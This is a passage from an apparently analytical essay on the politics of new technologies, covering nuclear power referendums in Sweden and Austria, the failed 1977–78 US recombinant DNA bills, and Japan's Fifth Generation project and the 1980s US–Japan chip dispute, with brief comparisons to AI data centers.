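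The strongest case for the accident as a cause comes from public opinion. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point just after it. *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, published in Resources, reports that the lead recovered to 19 points in August, disappeared for a time in the autumn around the release of the official investigation, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. At the time, supporters seemed to have permanently lost about half of their lead.

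The Three Mile Island accident hardly changed Americans' opinions about the safety of nuclear plants. In October 1978, 64 percent called the plants very or somewhat safe, and 67 percent did so the week after the accident. Opinions about having a plant nearby didn't change much either. Harris found 56 percent opposed and 35 percent in favor in October 1978, a sharp reversal from earlier years, and a CBS News and New York Times survey after the accident found nearly the same split.

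Support for building more nuclear plants in general was slightly higher just before the 1979 accident than in 1976. Cambridge Reports, a polling firm, found 48 percent in favor and 31 percent opposed in 1976, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. Lanouette reports that the same firm found 53 percent in favor and 29 percent opposed just before the accident. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* puts support well above 50 percent until the accident. The 1976 poll agrees only if the undecided are excluded, which raises support to 61 percent (48 of every 79 people with an opinion).

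Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap compiled three decades of polls on nuclear power in a 1994 article, and Rosa summarized the long series in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*. A large majority supported nuclear power before the Three Mile Island accident, and opinion was ambivalent afterwards. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 then turned a large majority against it, and in March 1999, 60 percent still opposed new plants while 26 percent favored them. Rosa therefore gives Three Mile Island considerable weight, but he also notes that most Americans already opposed a plant in their own community before that accident.

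The Three Mile Island accident weakened national support for building more reactors, but it can't explain the critical press, the lawsuits, the loss of the Joint Committee or the collapse in orders, which all came earlier. National opinion turned last, so a researcher who relied on it would have thought the industry was politically safe until 1979.

### Sweden: a campaign, a coalition and a referendum

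Nuclear power played no part in Sweden's 1973 election. Two years later, parliament adopted an energy program that included thirteen reactors, and the parties disagreed about it in an unusual way. The Social Democrats, who had governed for over four decades, and the Conservatives both supported nuclear power. The Liberals wanted fewer plants. The Centre Party, a former farmers' party that favored small, self-sufficient communities, opposed nuclear power, as did most of the Communists.

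Even so, the issue seemed forgotten a month before the September 1976 election, according to Petersson (1978) in *The 1976 Election*. The Social Democrats avoided it because their own voters were split. On August 25 the Centre leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, claimed at a press conference that Sweden could dismantle all its nuclear plants by 1985, and said he would never join a government that started up another one. Nuclear power dominated the rest of the campaign. For *The press and nuclear power 1976*, Holmberg and Branzén collected 2,807 items expressing views on the issue, including editorials, articles and advertisements, from 20 daily newspapers over five weeks, or about 28 per paper per week.

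The Social Democrats lost office after 44 years. Petersson directed the *Swedish election study 1976*, the country's first to cover nuclear power. From its interviews, he identified three decisive issues: reactors, bureaucracy, and union proposals to take ownership of private companies. He concluded that the Centre Party won voters from the Social Democrats, the Liberals and the Conservatives because of its stand on reactors. The party still lost one percentage point compared with 1973, but he thought it would have lost far more without that stand.

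*Sweden: Changing of the Guard*, an article about the election, reports that the two antinuclear parties, the Centre and the Communists, both lost ground and ended up with 103 of 349 seats. This is compatible with Petersson's finding, because he compares the Centre's result with what it would have been without the nuclear issue. But it does rule out the idea that the country as a whole turned against reactors.

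Only voters who switched between blocs could have changed the government. Social Democrats who moved to the Centre Party did this, but Conservatives who made the same move stayed within the winning bloc. The three non-socialist parties won 180 seats against 169, so they would have lost their majority if six seats, or 1.7 percent of the chamber, had gone the other way. The nuclear issue could well have moved that many voters, but so could the other two issues, and the published results don't separate their effects precisely enough to show that the nuclear issue alone brought the government down.

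Fälldin's promise caused trouble for the new government because his coalition partners favored nuclear power. Under him, the government started up another reactor, at Barsebäck. In September 1978 the three parties agreed to allow two more, with conditions. Centre activists were furious, the party was doing badly in the polls, and on October 5 Fälldin resigned. In *The Government Crisis in Sweden* (1979), Petersson attributes the coalition's fall to the nuclear issue alone. A Liberal minority government took over and soon agreed with the Social Democrats and Conservatives to run twelve reactors.

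On April 4, 1979, a week after the Three Mile Island accident began, the Social Democratic leader Olof Palme called for a referendum on nuclear power. The Liberal prime minister, who had always opposed a referendum, agreed within hours. Petersson thinks Palme acted mainly because opposition to nuclear power was growing fast among his party's members and because he feared how voters would react in the September election. Palme was trying to keep reactors out of the election campaign, after another party leader had made them central to his own in 1976.

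Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, and all three options on the ballot involved an eventual end to it. The Conservatives' option, which allowed twelve reactors in the meantime, got 18.9 percent. The Social Democrats and Liberals offered a similar plan with more public ownership, which got 39.1 percent. The Centre and the Communists proposed keeping only the six reactors already running and shutting them down within ten years, which got 38.7 percent. Parliament then decided to complete the twelve reactors and close them by 2010, but most were still running after that date. In *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space*, Holmberg and Hedberg (2013) describe nuclear power as still highly polarizing among voters.

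### Austria: a finished plant that never ran

Austria began building its only nuclear power plant in 1972, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, and by 1978 it was ready to start. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Socialist Party, which governed alone, wanted to use the plant, as did industry and the trade unions. But protests had grown, some Socialists opposed the plant, and the conservative People's Party, which had earlier supported nuclear power, was unwilling to share responsibility for starting it. Kreisky called a referendum on whether to put the plant into operation.

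On November 5, 1978, 50.5 percent voted no, a margin of about 29,000 votes out of some 3.2 million. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who supported nuclear power a reason to vote against it. Local experience also mattered. In Vorarlberg, in the far west, where people had been protesting against plans for a Swiss reactor just across the border, about 84 percent voted no.

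The margin was small enough that either Kreisky's hint that he might resign or the Swiss reactor may have decided the outcome, so the vote is weak evidence of what Austrians thought about nuclear power. In December parliament banned the use of nuclear fission for electricity, and Zwentendorf never operated. Kreisky stayed on despite losing the referendum. The vote had removed nuclear power as an issue in the parliamentary election of May 1979, in which his party won 51 percent, its best result ever.

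### The same machine in different party systems

American parties had little reason to fight a national election over reactors in the 1970s. Both parties included supporters and opponents of nuclear power, and a critic could achieve more by intervening in a licensing case or suing than by voting for a different president. *Political Frames and Legal Activity*, a comparison of four countries, lists the United States, West Germany and France, but not Sweden, as having considerable antinuclear litigation. In Sweden, proportional representation kept five parties in parliament, and a party with a quarter of the vote could stand out by opposing reactors. Once in a coalition, it could also bring down the government over the issue.

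The Swedish dispute was hard to settle because it cut across the usual division between left and right. Petersson maps the parties on two dimensions, one from left to right and the other from industrial growth to small-scale living. The Centre Party was close to the Liberals and Conservatives on the left-right dimension but far from them on growth, so the three could agree on taxes but not on energy. In Austria, two large parties dominated parliament and one had a majority of its own, so there was no governing coalition for the dispute to split. The opposition could use the referendum against the chancellor without having to say what it would do with the plant.

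France's experience suggests that the technology itself does not determine the politics. France built reactors based on an American design, and its public also heard about the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Yet by 2001 the country had canceled only two plants and got more than 75 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. A centralized state and a state-owned utility made the decisions, and opponents had few opportunities to block them.

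| Country | First power reactor | First electoral contest | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Shippingport, December 1957 | State: California, June 1976. National: presidential election, November 1980 | 18½ years to the state vote, almost 23 to the national one |
| Sweden | Oskarshamn 1, commercial operation from February 1972 | Parliamentary election, September 1976 | About 4½ years |
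| Austria | Zwentendorf, completed in 1978 but never started | National referendum, November 1978 | None; voters decided first |

1980 is a generous date for when nuclear power became an issue in American national politics. The Democratic platform that year promised to retire nuclear plants gradually as alternatives became available, and the Republican platform supported expansion, but voters were mostly thinking about inflation and the hostages in Iran. Counting from Ågesta, a small reactor that began heating a Stockholm suburb in 1964, would make the Swedish interval twelve years.

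The intervals differ by almost two decades, but the California, Swedish and Austrian votes all took place within 29 months of one another. This suggests that the timing of the votes depended less on how long a country had had reactors than on when the arguments against them became widely available. The first country to adopt the technology had to work out those arguments in its own hearings and courts, while later adopters could reuse them.

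### The comparison with data centers

In August 2026 James Pethokoukis, writing in his newsletter Faster, Please!, compared the loss of public trust in AI data centers with the earlier loss of trust in nuclear power. He says trust in the nuclear industry eroded over several decades, a process that ended suddenly at Three Mile Island, while Silicon Valley has used up its own trust in record time. He expects a different outcome for AI because economics hurt nuclear power as much as lost support did, and investors are still investing heavily in AI. The record of American reactor orders supports his point about nuclear economics. If the parallel holds, a rise in borrowing costs or a fall in expected profits would threaten data centers more than bad polls would.

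Physical differences between data centers and reactors limit the comparison. A data center contains no radioactive material, so it has no equivalent of a meltdown that could frighten people hundreds of miles away. Developers can often finish one in a year or two, whereas the Shoreham plant in New York took 12 years and Diablo Canyon in California took 17. Opponents of a reactor had time to find lawyers, win a court case and change the rules before it opened, but opponents of a data center usually have to act before construction starts, which makes the local permit more important. The United States also has thousands of data centers, compared with 191 reactors planned or under construction and a few dozen running in September 1974, so many more communities can now have disputes at the same time.

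## Recombinant DNA research and the laws that Congress did not pass

Recombinant DNA became a political issue while it was still only a laboratory technique, whereas nuclear power became one after utilities had planned reactors near people's homes. Researchers themselves warned of the risks, a city council halted some of the work, and committees in both houses of Congress approved bills to regulate it. By the end of 1978 the bills had failed and Congress had lost most of its interest.

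### What scientists feared

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA, the molecule that carries genes, and join pieces from different organisms. They used enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences. One of these enzymes leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces it has cut can attach to each other, whatever species they came from. A researcher can splice a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid back into a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides. The spliced molecule is called recombinant DNA. Biologists wanted to use it to study single genes and make drugs such as insulin.

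The bacterium was usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Another biologist called him to object that the combination might end up in *E. coli*, and Berg postponed that part of the experiment. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, during most of the dispute, so he was also defending his own record.

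In July 1974 Berg and a small group of colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. Nobody had seen such an organism cause harm, but the group worried that one might escape and spread before anyone understood it. They also asked NIH to draw up safety rules and called an international meeting.

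In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. The organizers limited the agenda to technical safety. Sixteen journalists attended on the condition that they publish nothing until the conference ended. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, circulated a letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, but the conference did not formally discuss it. On the last day, the participants agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for those that seemed riskier. Only four or five people voted no. The precautions included special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

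The scientists thought they had reassured the public. But according to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers, which had paid little attention to the subject, began printing frightening headlines. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, held a hearing two months later and complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

### The Cambridge moratorium

On June 23, 1976, NIH issued guidelines that assigned each kind of experiment to one of four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4, and banned a few kinds outright. The guidelines bound only research that NIH funded. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the American debate, notes that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its first hearing the same day. Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the city, some of its own biologists objected, and a local weekly had published an exposé.

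In the hearings recorded in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. He also warned of a Frankenstein. Cambridge Day reports that Vellucci loathed Harvard and played this up during the hearings, so an old quarrel between the city and the university helped draw political attention to a technical question.

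On July 7 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also set up a review board of residents, who questioned experts on both sides for five months and recommended in January 1977 that the research be allowed. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that Vellucci asked to extend the moratorium by 90 days and got 30. In February the council unanimously passed an ordinance that permitted the work under rules somewhat stricter than the federal ones. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that even Vellucci voted for it.

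The moratorium had lasted seven months. Harvard researchers complained that scientists elsewhere had overtaken them, citing a University of California discovery in the spring of 1977 that they might have made themselves. Other places followed Cambridge with their own rules. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) lists state laws in Maryland and New York and ordinances in five more towns.

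### The bills of 1977 and 1978

Kennedy had already tried a mild measure in late 1975, when he and two Republican senators proposed a commission to study new biomedical science, including recombinant DNA. The Senate passed the bill in May 1976, but the House did not.

Members of Congress introduced sixteen measures on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, fourteen of them in 1977, by Spivak and colleagues' count. Some would only have set up a study commission. Others would have licensed laboratories, and at least one would have halted all the research until someone had assessed the risk. Every sponsor was a Democrat, but Democrats controlled both houses, and six of the measures had Republican co-sponsors. Nine had no co-sponsors, which is a reason not to read too much into the total.

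The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) nevertheless found near consensus that some federal law would pass, and saw the open questions as how broad and how strict it would be. The two bills that got furthest were Kennedy's in the Senate and one in the House. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* and Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* describe Kennedy's bill. Burke Zimmerman, a member of the House subcommittee staff, wrote a memorandum on the House bill (Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*).

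| | Senate bill S. 1217 | House bill H.R. 11192 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Edward Kennedy | Harley Staggers, with Paul Rogers |
| Main provisions | An 11-member commission, with a majority of non-biologists, would license laboratories and send inspectors; fines of up to $10,000 a day | The NIH safety rules would apply to everyone, including companies, for two years; fines of $5,000 |
| Stricter local rules | Allowed | Allowed only if necessary to protect health or the environment |
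| Furthest point | Committee approval, July 1977 | Approval by two committees, March and April 1978 |

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982) reports that neither bill reached the floor. In October 1977, Senate Majority Leader Robert Byrd had S. 1217 moved to a part of the calendar for bills the Senate has set aside.

The main dispute was over preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides state or local law. After Cambridge acted, many researchers wanted a federal law because it could stop other cities from doing the same. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called "Friends of DNA", hired a lobbyist and sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 universities. Environmental groups opposed preemption, and Kennedy defended the right of cities to set stricter rules. When the House committee approved its bill, opponents complained that Staggers had ignored a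 request for a recorded vote on the preemption clause. Chira's *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill* reports that a consultant for Harvard called the bill "acceptable".

By June 1978 a House vote seemed near, but Kennedy was reportedly losing enthusiasm for his own bill. He and Senator Adlai Stevenson III had asked the health secretary to apply the NIH rules to everyone under an existing law on communicable disease, which would have made a new statute unnecessary. The department replied that this might exceed the secretary's authority, Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA*. The House vote never took place. In 1980 Stevenson introduced a much weaker bill, which would only have required private laboratories to notify the government of their work, and Congress did not act on it either.

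### Why none of them passed

One explanation is that the danger turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* describes how some of the scientists who had first warned of the danger changed their minds and worked against Kennedy's strictest provisions.

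The timing only partly fits this explanation, because the Senate committee approved Kennedy's bill a month after Falmouth and the House committees approved theirs the following spring. The new view rested more on reasoning from what biologists knew about *E. coli* than on tests of recombinant organisms. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected that NIH was weakening its rules without any program to measure the risk. NIH did loosen the guidelines in December 1978, before it published its plan for a risk-assessment program the following April.

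Lobbying by scientists is another possible reason that Congress passed no law. It was effective enough to shape the House bill, and Staggers at one stage asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill. A West German case suggests that organized researchers can also stop a law. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a federal bill on genetic engineering failed there in 1980 because research organizations such as the Max Planck Society resisted it. But by 1978 American universities wanted Congress to pass a bill with strong preemption, and they lobbied for one without success. Their pressure did make a compromise with Kennedy harder, since he would not accept the preemption clause, which mattered most to them.

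Zimmerman blamed procedure for the failure of the 1977 bills. In his account, the committees, the White House and most scientists agreed that the NIH guidelines should be the safety standard for everyone, but the bills contained so much administrative detail that members proposed too many amendments to them. He was promoting a simpler bill at the time, so he had reason to stress how little the sides disagreed. But his bill removed much of that detail and still stalled, which suggests that detail wasn't the main obstacle.

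The guidelines may have made a law seem unnecessary. Other federal agencies soon required the researchers they funded to follow them, and most companies complied voluntarily, so only a small part of the research would be free of the rules if Congress did nothing. But Spivak and colleagues think that at first the guidelines' publication probably caused the burst of bills, because it showed that the technique was in practical use and because several legislators found the rules too weak. NIH answered some of this criticism in December 1978 by adding fourteen members to its advisory committee, six of them non-biologists.

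Each of these explanations best fits a different stage. In 1978 the sponsors and lobbyists still disagreed mainly about preemption, so that dispute probably accounts for the stalemate. The guidelines made the stalemate tolerable, because most laboratories were already following the rules the House bill would have imposed. The change in expert opinion explains why nobody tried very hard to revive the bills afterwards. In 1978 scientists also used the technique to produce human insulin, which gave legislators a benefit to weigh against a risk that had not materialized.

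### An issue without voters

Recombinant DNA research received considerable attention in Congress but almost none in elections. Four congressional committees held extensive hearings on it in 1977, but the parties did not divide over it, and there is no sign that it decided a congressional race. Most participants in the debate were scientists, university officials, environmental groups, legislators and residents of university towns.

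Wilson's scheme, in which people near a site organize before a national dispute begins, fits this case badly. The first people to object were biologists, who stood to lose research time if others acted on their warnings. The first Senate hearing and Kennedy's commission bill also came before the Cambridge moratorium. The local dispute mattered later, when Congress moved from studying the research to regulating it. By then the scientists were the ones looking for a more favorable venue, and they turned to Congress after losing in a city council.

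Interest faded because most of the experts who had described the danger said they had overestimated it, and not, as in Downs's cycle, because the public learned what a solution would cost. Nothing in the public's own experience gave it reason to doubt them, since recombinant DNA had not raised anyone's bills or made anyone sick. The nearest thing to a scandal came in 1977, when researchers in San Francisco admitted that they had copied a rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. Stevenson questioned them at a tense hearing that November, but they had destroyed the material and nobody had been harmed.

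The case suggests that experts can reduce the attention they have drawn to an issue, provided that the public sees no harm in daily life and no political party has taken a side. That would matter for the AI researchers who appealed for a slowdown in 2026, if they later changed their minds. But this is a single case, and it could have ended differently if there had been a laboratory accident in 1977. The experts also had help from a board of Cambridge residents, who had no research of their own to protect and judged the work acceptable after hearing both sides. Vellucci would probably have given less weight to a statement from Harvard's biologists alone.

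Attention in Washington to recombinant DNA research rose after the Asilomar conference in early 1975 and had largely faded by the end of 1978. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of biotechnology companies around Boston, follows local disputes that continued after the federal debate ended. *The Biology Business* describes renewed attention in 1980, when companies began to scale up production and apply for patents on bacteria.

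The more serious objection is that the experts had persuaded people only that weakened bacteria in a closed laboratory were safe, which was little evidence about the safety of organisms that companies meant to release or sell. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts how a heated public debate in West Germany led to a strict gene technology law in May 1990, a decade after the earlier attempt had failed. The same year, the European Community adopted separate rules for the contained use of modified microorganisms and the deliberate release of modified organisms. Within a few years the technology was being used in food, and biotechnology became a political issue again, this time with consumers involved.

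## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the chip dispute of the 1980s

AI research and computer chips first became national political issues in the early 1980s. The Japanese government had announced a plan to build intelligent machines, so in 1983 members of Congress worried that American computer scientists were moving too slowly, whereas in 1977 they had worried that American biologists were moving too fast. Over the next five years Congress paid for AI research, loosened antitrust law and voted almost unanimously for action against Japan, although few voters were following the subject.

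### What Japan announced

*Introduction to the fifth generation* recounts that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) held a conference in October 1981 to announce a new national project, alongside others in supercomputing and robotics. MITI counted four earlier generations of computers, starting with vacuum-tube machines. Engineers hoped the fifth would reason with stored knowledge and understand ordinary language.

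The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Suppose the facts are that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, and the rule is that a parent's mother is a grandmother. The computer can derive that Anna is Carla's grandmother. A useful system might need thousands of rules, and a computer that takes one step at a time would search them slowly, so MITI wanted machines with many processors that could search in parallel.

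The newly created Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) ran the project from 1982. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts its cost at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) from 1982 to 1992, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. The project alarmed several governments, although it cost only roughly $40 million a year.

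Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford University, and the writer Pamela McCorduck helped spread the alarm with their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that Japan was about to take the lead in AI from the United States, as it had with other American inventions. Many computer scientists derided Feigenbaum as "chicken little", according to *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's 2002 history of the main American response. But his testimony made a strong impression on the House science committee. One of his suggestions was to assign the American response to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had long funded his research.

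DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, and the head of its computing office, Robert Kahn, had visited Japan to judge the threat. They concluded that Japan was far behind the United States in AI and was taking the wrong approach.

### The American and European responses

Cooper and Kahn still wanted a large computing program, and they pitched it differently to each audience. They told computer scientists mostly about new research money. They told military officers about a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. Their most persuasive argument to Congress was competition from Japan. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted to Roland and Shiman.

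Some people in Congress were already more worried about Japan than DARPA was. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million for the first year, and Battista recommended substantially more. Congress approved the Strategic Computing Initiative in a defense spending law that President Reagan signed on December 8, 1983. The Pentagon then planned to spend $95 million in fiscal year 1985, according to a trade newspaper article that Newman (1984) reposted in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*. This budget was more than twice the Japanese project's yearly average.

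Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that began as an electronic discussion among researchers worried about nuclear war, opposed the initiative, objecting that DARPA was paying for "killer robots". Its members doubted that any foreseeable AI could tell friendly soldiers or children from enemies, and they feared that unreliable software might one day control nuclear weapons. At a hearing on missile defense, Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden pressed Cooper on whether a president would have time to make a decision before an automated system fired. The funding continued despite these objections, and Roland and Shiman think the group's opposition made the initiative more credible inside the Pentagon.

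| Response | Start | Money | Main promoters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States | December 1983 | About $1 billion over ten years | DARPA, with support from House Armed Services staff |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), United States | January 1983 | Research budget of nearly $70 million by 1985, from member companies | Computer and chip companies |
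| Alvey Programme, Britain | Approved 1983, ran 1984–1990 | £350 million, including £200 million from the government | Kenneth Baker, minister for information technology |
| ESPRIT, European Community | February 1984 | 1.5 billion European currency units over five years, half from the Community | Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, and twelve electronics companies |

MCC was a private consortium in which competing companies shared the cost of research. Its members risked antitrust lawsuits, in which a successful plaintiff can normally collect three times the damage suffered. Congress reduced that risk with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which limited the liability of such ventures to the actual damage.

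In Britain and the European Community, ministers and officials, rather than members of parliament, took the lead. A British delegation of academics, civil servants and businesspeople attended the Tokyo conference in 1981, and a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom then drew up the program. The government announced it in the spring of 1983, shortly before a general election in which the main issues were unemployment, defense and divisions in the Labour Party.

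### The memory-chip dispute

Japanese competition in memory chips was a more immediate problem for American companies. Most of the dispute concerned DRAMs, the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. DRAMs from different companies are almost perfectly interchangeable, so buyers choose mainly on price and reliability. Between 1978 and 1986, the American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 to 20 percent, while the Japanese share rose from under 30 to 75 percent (Irwin 1996, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*).

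Japanese chipmakers gained most of this market share in recessions. American companies cut investment when demand fell, but their Japanese rivals, which often had close ties to large banks, kept building factories. When demand recovered, only the Japanese had enough capacity to meet it. They also made fewer defective chips, and the strong dollar of the early 1980s helped their exports. MITI had supported joint research with $200 million between 1976 and 1979. Irwin considers this support modest, but American chipmakers used it to argue that Japan was competing unfairly.

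American chipmakers founded the Semiconductor Industry Association in 1977. When executives warned President Carter's trade representative about Japanese competition, he reportedly answered "so?" In 1982 Reagan's trade representative, William Brock, advised the association against filing a formal complaint because the industry still looked healthy. Executives pressed hardest for help during industry recessions and lost interest when orders picked up.

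The chip market collapsed in 1985. The price of one common DRAM chip fell from about $31 in early 1984 to $3 by the middle of 1985, and chipmakers that sold on the open market cut around 55,000 jobs in nine months. On June 14, 1985, the Semiconductor Industry Association filed a petition under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. The petition's main evidence was that American companies had 55 percent of the European chip market but only 11 percent of the Japanese one.

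Government economists found the petition weak. Japan had removed its formal quotas in 1975, and the association could not name a current rule that kept American chips out. A federal study attributed three-quarters of the American companies' lost revenue in 1985 to falling demand and a quarter to lost market share. But the trade deficit was growing, and the Reagan administration wanted to look tough on Japan so that Congress would not pass a protectionist trade law. A complaint that asked Japan to open its market suited this strategy.

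Much of the pressure came from members of Congress from California, where about a third of the industry's employees worked. Senator Alan Cranston, a Democrat, arranged for executives to meet the secretary of state, and Senator Pete Wilson, a Republican, was equally active. In May 1986 the House voted 408–5 to recommend retaliation if talks failed. Several companies and the Commerce Department had also opened cases against Japanese dumping, or selling abroad at less than fair value. Japanese companies faced duties of up to 188 percent in these cases.

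Japan gave in on July 30, 1986, just before the deadline, and the two governments signed an agreement on September 2. Japan promised to prevent dumping in the United States, monitor prices in other countries and encourage its companies to buy foreign chips. In a secret letter, it also recognized the American industry's "expectation" of slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. The US government treated this as a commitment, but Japan denied it was one.

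MITI tried to stop dumping by restricting exports, which raised prices in the United States but not, at first, in other countries. Irwin repeats stories of smugglers who bought chips in Asia and drove them across the border from Canada or Mexico, saving more than $40,000 per carload. The foreign share of the Japanese market barely moved from 8.5 percent. On March 19, 1987, the Senate voted 93–0 for Wilson's resolution demanding that the administration enforce the agreement. TIME's *A Mix of Admiration, Envy and Anger* quotes Wilson telling his colleagues that the "Japanese semiconductor Godzilla is now destroying everything but Tokyo". In April, Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 percent on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools, the first such sanctions against Japan since the Second World War, according to Kunkel's *Semiconductor agreement*.

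### Toshiba and SEMATECH

The best-known image of the conflict comes from an affair involving Toshiba, one of the largest producers of memory chips, though the affair had nothing to do with those chips. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, secretly sold the Soviet Union milling machines and computer equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The sales broke the rules Western governments used to keep advanced technology from communist countries. Those rules were a forerunner of today's export controls on AI chips.

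In July 1987 eight members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio-cassette recorder with sledgehammers on the Capitol grounds. The Senate then voted to bar Toshiba from an American market worth $2.5 billion a year to the company. The Los Angeles Times article *Intense Lobbying Cools U.S. Anger at Toshiba* describes how one of the most sophisticated lobbying campaigns in years weakened the proposal. The 1988 trade act banned imports from a Toshiba subsidiary for three years, but the parent company lost only its sales to the federal government. The sanctions would have been expensive for Toshiba's American customers, and no organized group of voters was demanding them.

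Government funding for SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers, lasted longer. In 1987, a Pentagon advisory board warned that the armed forces were coming to depend on foreign chips. That December, Congress approved about $100 million a year for the consortium to improve manufacturing methods, and its member companies matched the money. SEMATECH went further than MCC because the government was now helping to pay for an industry's commercial recovery.

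### Whether voters cared

The American public was much calmer about Japan than Congress was. In a poll taken for TIME about two months before its spring 1987 article, 68 percent thought Japan was winning markets mainly because it made good products at a good price, while only 24 percent thought the main reason was unfair practices. Sixty percent favored limits on Japanese imports and 35 percent opposed them, but only 48 percent favored tariffs that would raise prices, with 44 percent opposed. The treasurer of a Japanese-owned chemical company in Atlanta guessed that 198 of its 200 employees knew nothing about the trade dispute.

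Even steelworkers in Youngstown, Ohio, who had lost their jobs to imports mostly blamed their own companies and government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Postwar Admiration of U.S. Fading in Japan*. Hostility toward Japan had been stronger in the recession of the early 1980s, when auto workers smashed Japanese cars. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1986 Chicago Council Survey* found that support for protectionism had fallen since 1982, although the trade deficit had become massive.

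The chip dispute was unlikely to start a mass movement. The industry employed about 184,000 people in 1989, compared with nearly 1.7 million in textiles and clothing. Its workers were well paid and could often move to other technology companies. Irwin finds that labor was largely silent in the dispute, and that almost all the witnesses at congressional hearings on the industry were executives or industry officials.

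The 1988 presidential campaign showed that trade in cars could win votes. Representative Richard Gephardt of Missouri, a Democrat, built his campaign on trade but was far behind in January. He then ran a television advertisement saying that South Korean taxes and tariffs raised the price of a $10,000 Chrysler to $48,000. He won the Iowa caucuses and came second in New Hampshire. His deputy campaign manager told the Los Angeles Times (*‘Hyundai’ TV Ad Boosts Gephardt*) that the campaign had chosen Korea over Japan because Korea's tariff figures were more striking. The advertisement was about cars and the workers who built them, and didn't mention chips or computers.

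On March 8 Gephardt won only Missouri among the 20 states that held contests. In Michigan, the center of the car industry, just 7 percent of union households supported him in a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Gephardt Courts Unionists but Poll Is Gloomy* (1988). He left the race after finishing third there. The Christian Science Monitor's *Narrow focus fells Gephardt* points out that his rivals had adopted much of his trade message, and his staff also blamed a lack of money. His defeat is therefore weak evidence that voters didn't care about trade. We also can't infer from his early success that they cared about semiconductors.

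Public alarm about Japan grew after most of the action in Congress. The share of Americans who saw Japan's economic success as a threat rose from 21 percent in 1984 to 40 percent in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Exercises Power Generously While Exercising PR Abominably*. In early 1989, a large Gallup survey found the public considerably more worried than business and government leaders about foreign investment and America's economic position, a reversal of the mood two years before. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1990 Chicago Council Survey* found that both the public and leaders expected Japanese economic power to be a more critical threat than the Soviet military. By November 1991, 77 percent of Americans called Japan an economic threat.

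Some of this increase probably came from the end of the Cold War, which left room for another rival, and some from the weakening American economy. Pew Research Center (1990) noted that anti-Japanese sentiment had soared as economic expectations fell. Years of speeches in Washington may also have had an effect, as Zaller's theory would predict, but the polls can't separate these causes.

### Why attention faded

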